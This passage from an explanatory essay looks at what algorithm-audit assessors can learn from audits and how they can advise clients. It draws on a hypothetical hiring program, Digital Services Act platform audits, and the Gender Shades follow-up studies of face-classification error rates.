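An auditor who covered the warehouse jobs would report the ratio of 0.60, and the assessor can look for the cause. Suppose both versions favour applicants with a forklift licence, which few of the women have, but only one in ten of the warehouse jobs involves driving a forklift. The assessor could advise the employer to have the vendor make the program ignore the licence for the other warehouse jobs, and could then help test the change. The assessor could also ask why the program still selects slightly fewer women than men for customer-service jobs, although the ratio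 of 0.89 meets the criterion.

Assessors could similarly advise platforms after an audit under the Digital Services Act. The Act requires platforms to assess their "systemic risks", such as harm to public health or civic debate, every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviews all 19 audits from the first round. The auditors mostly checked whether platforms had documented a process. At least three recommended a clearer policy on when a launch needs a risk assessment, without deciding whether any past launch had needed one. An assessor could help the platform decide which planned features are risky enough to need an assessment, and work out what might go wrong with them.

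### Preparing for the next audit

Much of the preparation is ordinary and useful. The assessor explains the criteria to the client's staff, collects the documents the auditor will need, and runs a trial audit to find what is missing. In the invented case, the employer could change its application form months before the auditor asks again about applicants' race, and try to obtain the vendor's logs while there is still time to settle a dispute over access.

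The client should start early, because an audit often covers a whole period rather than a single day. Google Maps published the terms of service for one of its products in only three of the EU's 24 official languages until 27 April 2025, then added the rest. EY tested the new version and found that it complied from 28 April. EY still recorded a fault, because the audit year had begun the previous June and the terms had not complied for about 91% of it. If a rule requires a procedure to work for 95% of the year, the procedure can fail for only about 18 days.

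Preparing for an audit can also improve the result without fixing the program. Suppose the employer's next audit covers both kinds of job, and the employer reports them together. Across the two, version 3.4 selects 285 of 1,100 women (25.9%) and 420 of 1,400 men (30%), so the impact ratio is 0.86. The program passes, but women who apply to the warehouse are no better off. An assessor who recommends combining the jobs for this reason is coaching the client to pass the test. Removing the irrelevant licence from the ranking would also raise the ratio, and it would fix the fault.

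Preparing a client for an audit can be hard to distinguish from coaching it. Better records may not directly help applicants, but they let the auditor measure the program's effects more accurately. A practice interview can teach staff where to find a document or how to avoid an awkward subject. The assessor should ask whether the preparation will make the audit a more accurate account of how the system treats people. It would also help if the client gave the auditor a copy of the assessor's advice, since a client that would be embarrassed to do so has probably received some coaching.

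### What platforms changed after their audits

Platforms also publish audit implementation reports, in which they respond to their auditors' recommendations. For the year to May 2025, EY audited Google's five largest services against a total of 352 obligations and reached a negative conclusion on 21. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion on a service negative, so all five services received a negative opinion even though they met 94% of the obligations. An assessor would learn much more from the 21 findings than from the overall opinions.

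Google reported that it had fixed 18 of the 21 faults. It fixed 11 during the audit year, including nine from the previous year's audit, and EY checked all 11 fixes. Google reported fixing another seven after the audit year, but readers have only its own statement as evidence. An assessor could therefore rely more on the first 11 fixes than on the other seven, and should ask what happened to the remaining three faults.

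The company's promises also varied in firmness. EY found that 23 of YouTube's policies were missing in two official languages and recommended publishing them. YouTube promised to assess the policies and then act "to the extent necessary and appropriate". Google Shopping lacked a summary of one policy, and the company agreed to provide it.

Across the industry, KPMG found that the share of negative conclusions fell from 11% in the 2024 reports to 6% in the 2025 reports. There were no longer any negative conclusions on the rules for recommender systems, which choose what users see, though many platforms still didn't explain well enough how much weight their systems give to different factors. But the share rose from 15% to 43% for the duty to tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how they can contest it. KPMG saw short-term corrections in this area but little evidence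 that they would last.

The overall improvement is hard to interpret. Four of the 23 services were undergoing their first audit, so the two years don't cover the same ones. The percentages also seem to leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion, so a negative conclusion can drop out of the figures if the next auditor reaches no conclusion on that obligation. KPMG audits platforms under the Act, so it has an interest in showing that the audits work.

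A negative conclusion in one audit can be missing from the next, as happened at X. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, found that the company had not properly assessed or reduced its systemic risks. For example, X had not considered that its policy of leaving some borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people might create risk as well as reduce it. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing uncertainty about the law and an open investigation by the European Commission. It then hired a different auditor, BDO, which gave no conclusion on matters the Commission was investigating. Albert regards this as a sign that the system is too easy to game. X could reasonably say that the Commission might disagree with FTI, but this doesn't explain why it left the gaps in its own risk assessment. An assessor working for X would probably learn more about those risks from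 FTI's audit than from BDO's.

The 2026 round is still incomplete. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) examined the documents available by 1 December. Most companies now compare their protection of children with the Commission's guidelines, and Snapchat has added risks such as the recruitment of children into crime. These changes seem to come from the new guidelines more than from earlier audits.

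Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI, which also audits Pornhub, rejected that argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. An assessor could at least test the company's argument, for instance by measuring where users go in places that already require age checks.

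No published study shows that an outside assessor used any of these audits to advise a platform. Platforms may well have hired such advisers privately, but the public documents show mainly what auditors recommended and what companies say they did. Hartmann and colleagues explain that the Act gives approved researchers access to platforms' data, so these researchers might eventually provide independent evidence on whether users are safer.

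### Face analysis after a public audit

The best-known study of what companies did after an algorithm audit is an older one about the response to Gender Shades. In Gender Shades, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that classify a face as male or female. The programs made far more errors for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. The researchers sent the companies their results in December 2017 and named them publicly in February 2018. No law or standard set an acceptable error rate, so Gender Shades was not an audit against set criteria in Hasan and colleagues' sense.

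*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions of their systems within seven months of the first audit. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and overall error rates by 5.7 to 8.3 points. The gap between the highest and lowest group error rates had shrunk at every company, though much less at IBM.

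| | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft** | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| **Megvii** | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| **IBM** | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |

The companies didn't have the test photographs, so they could not have trained their programs on them. The researchers also tested two companies that the first audit had not covered. Amazon's program misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and the program from Kairos, a smaller company, misclassified 22.5%. These error rates make it less likely that the whole industry had solved the problem on its own.

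However, the researchers had not tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so nobody knows whether those programs had improved as well. The three audited companies may already have been working on new versions. IBM released its version only 66 days after receiving the results, so it may have reacted quickly or started earlier. The audit probably contributed to the improvement, but the study can't show how much.

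A later test suggests that the companies' progress may have been narrow. *Saving Face* (2020) reports that Microsoft's program identified gender correctly 99.9% of the time but age only 74.1% of the time. Amazon's program, which had by then also faced a public audit on gender, scored 99.8% on gender and 58.4% on age. This comparison alone is weak evidence, because judging age is harder than choosing between two categories. But Microsoft's program was also only 79.9% accurate at judging whether a person was smiling, a task that has two possible answers.

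There is no public evidence that any of these companies brought in outside assessors to work from the audit. An assessor working from it would have had good reason to test age and smiling too, because Gender Shades examined only gender.
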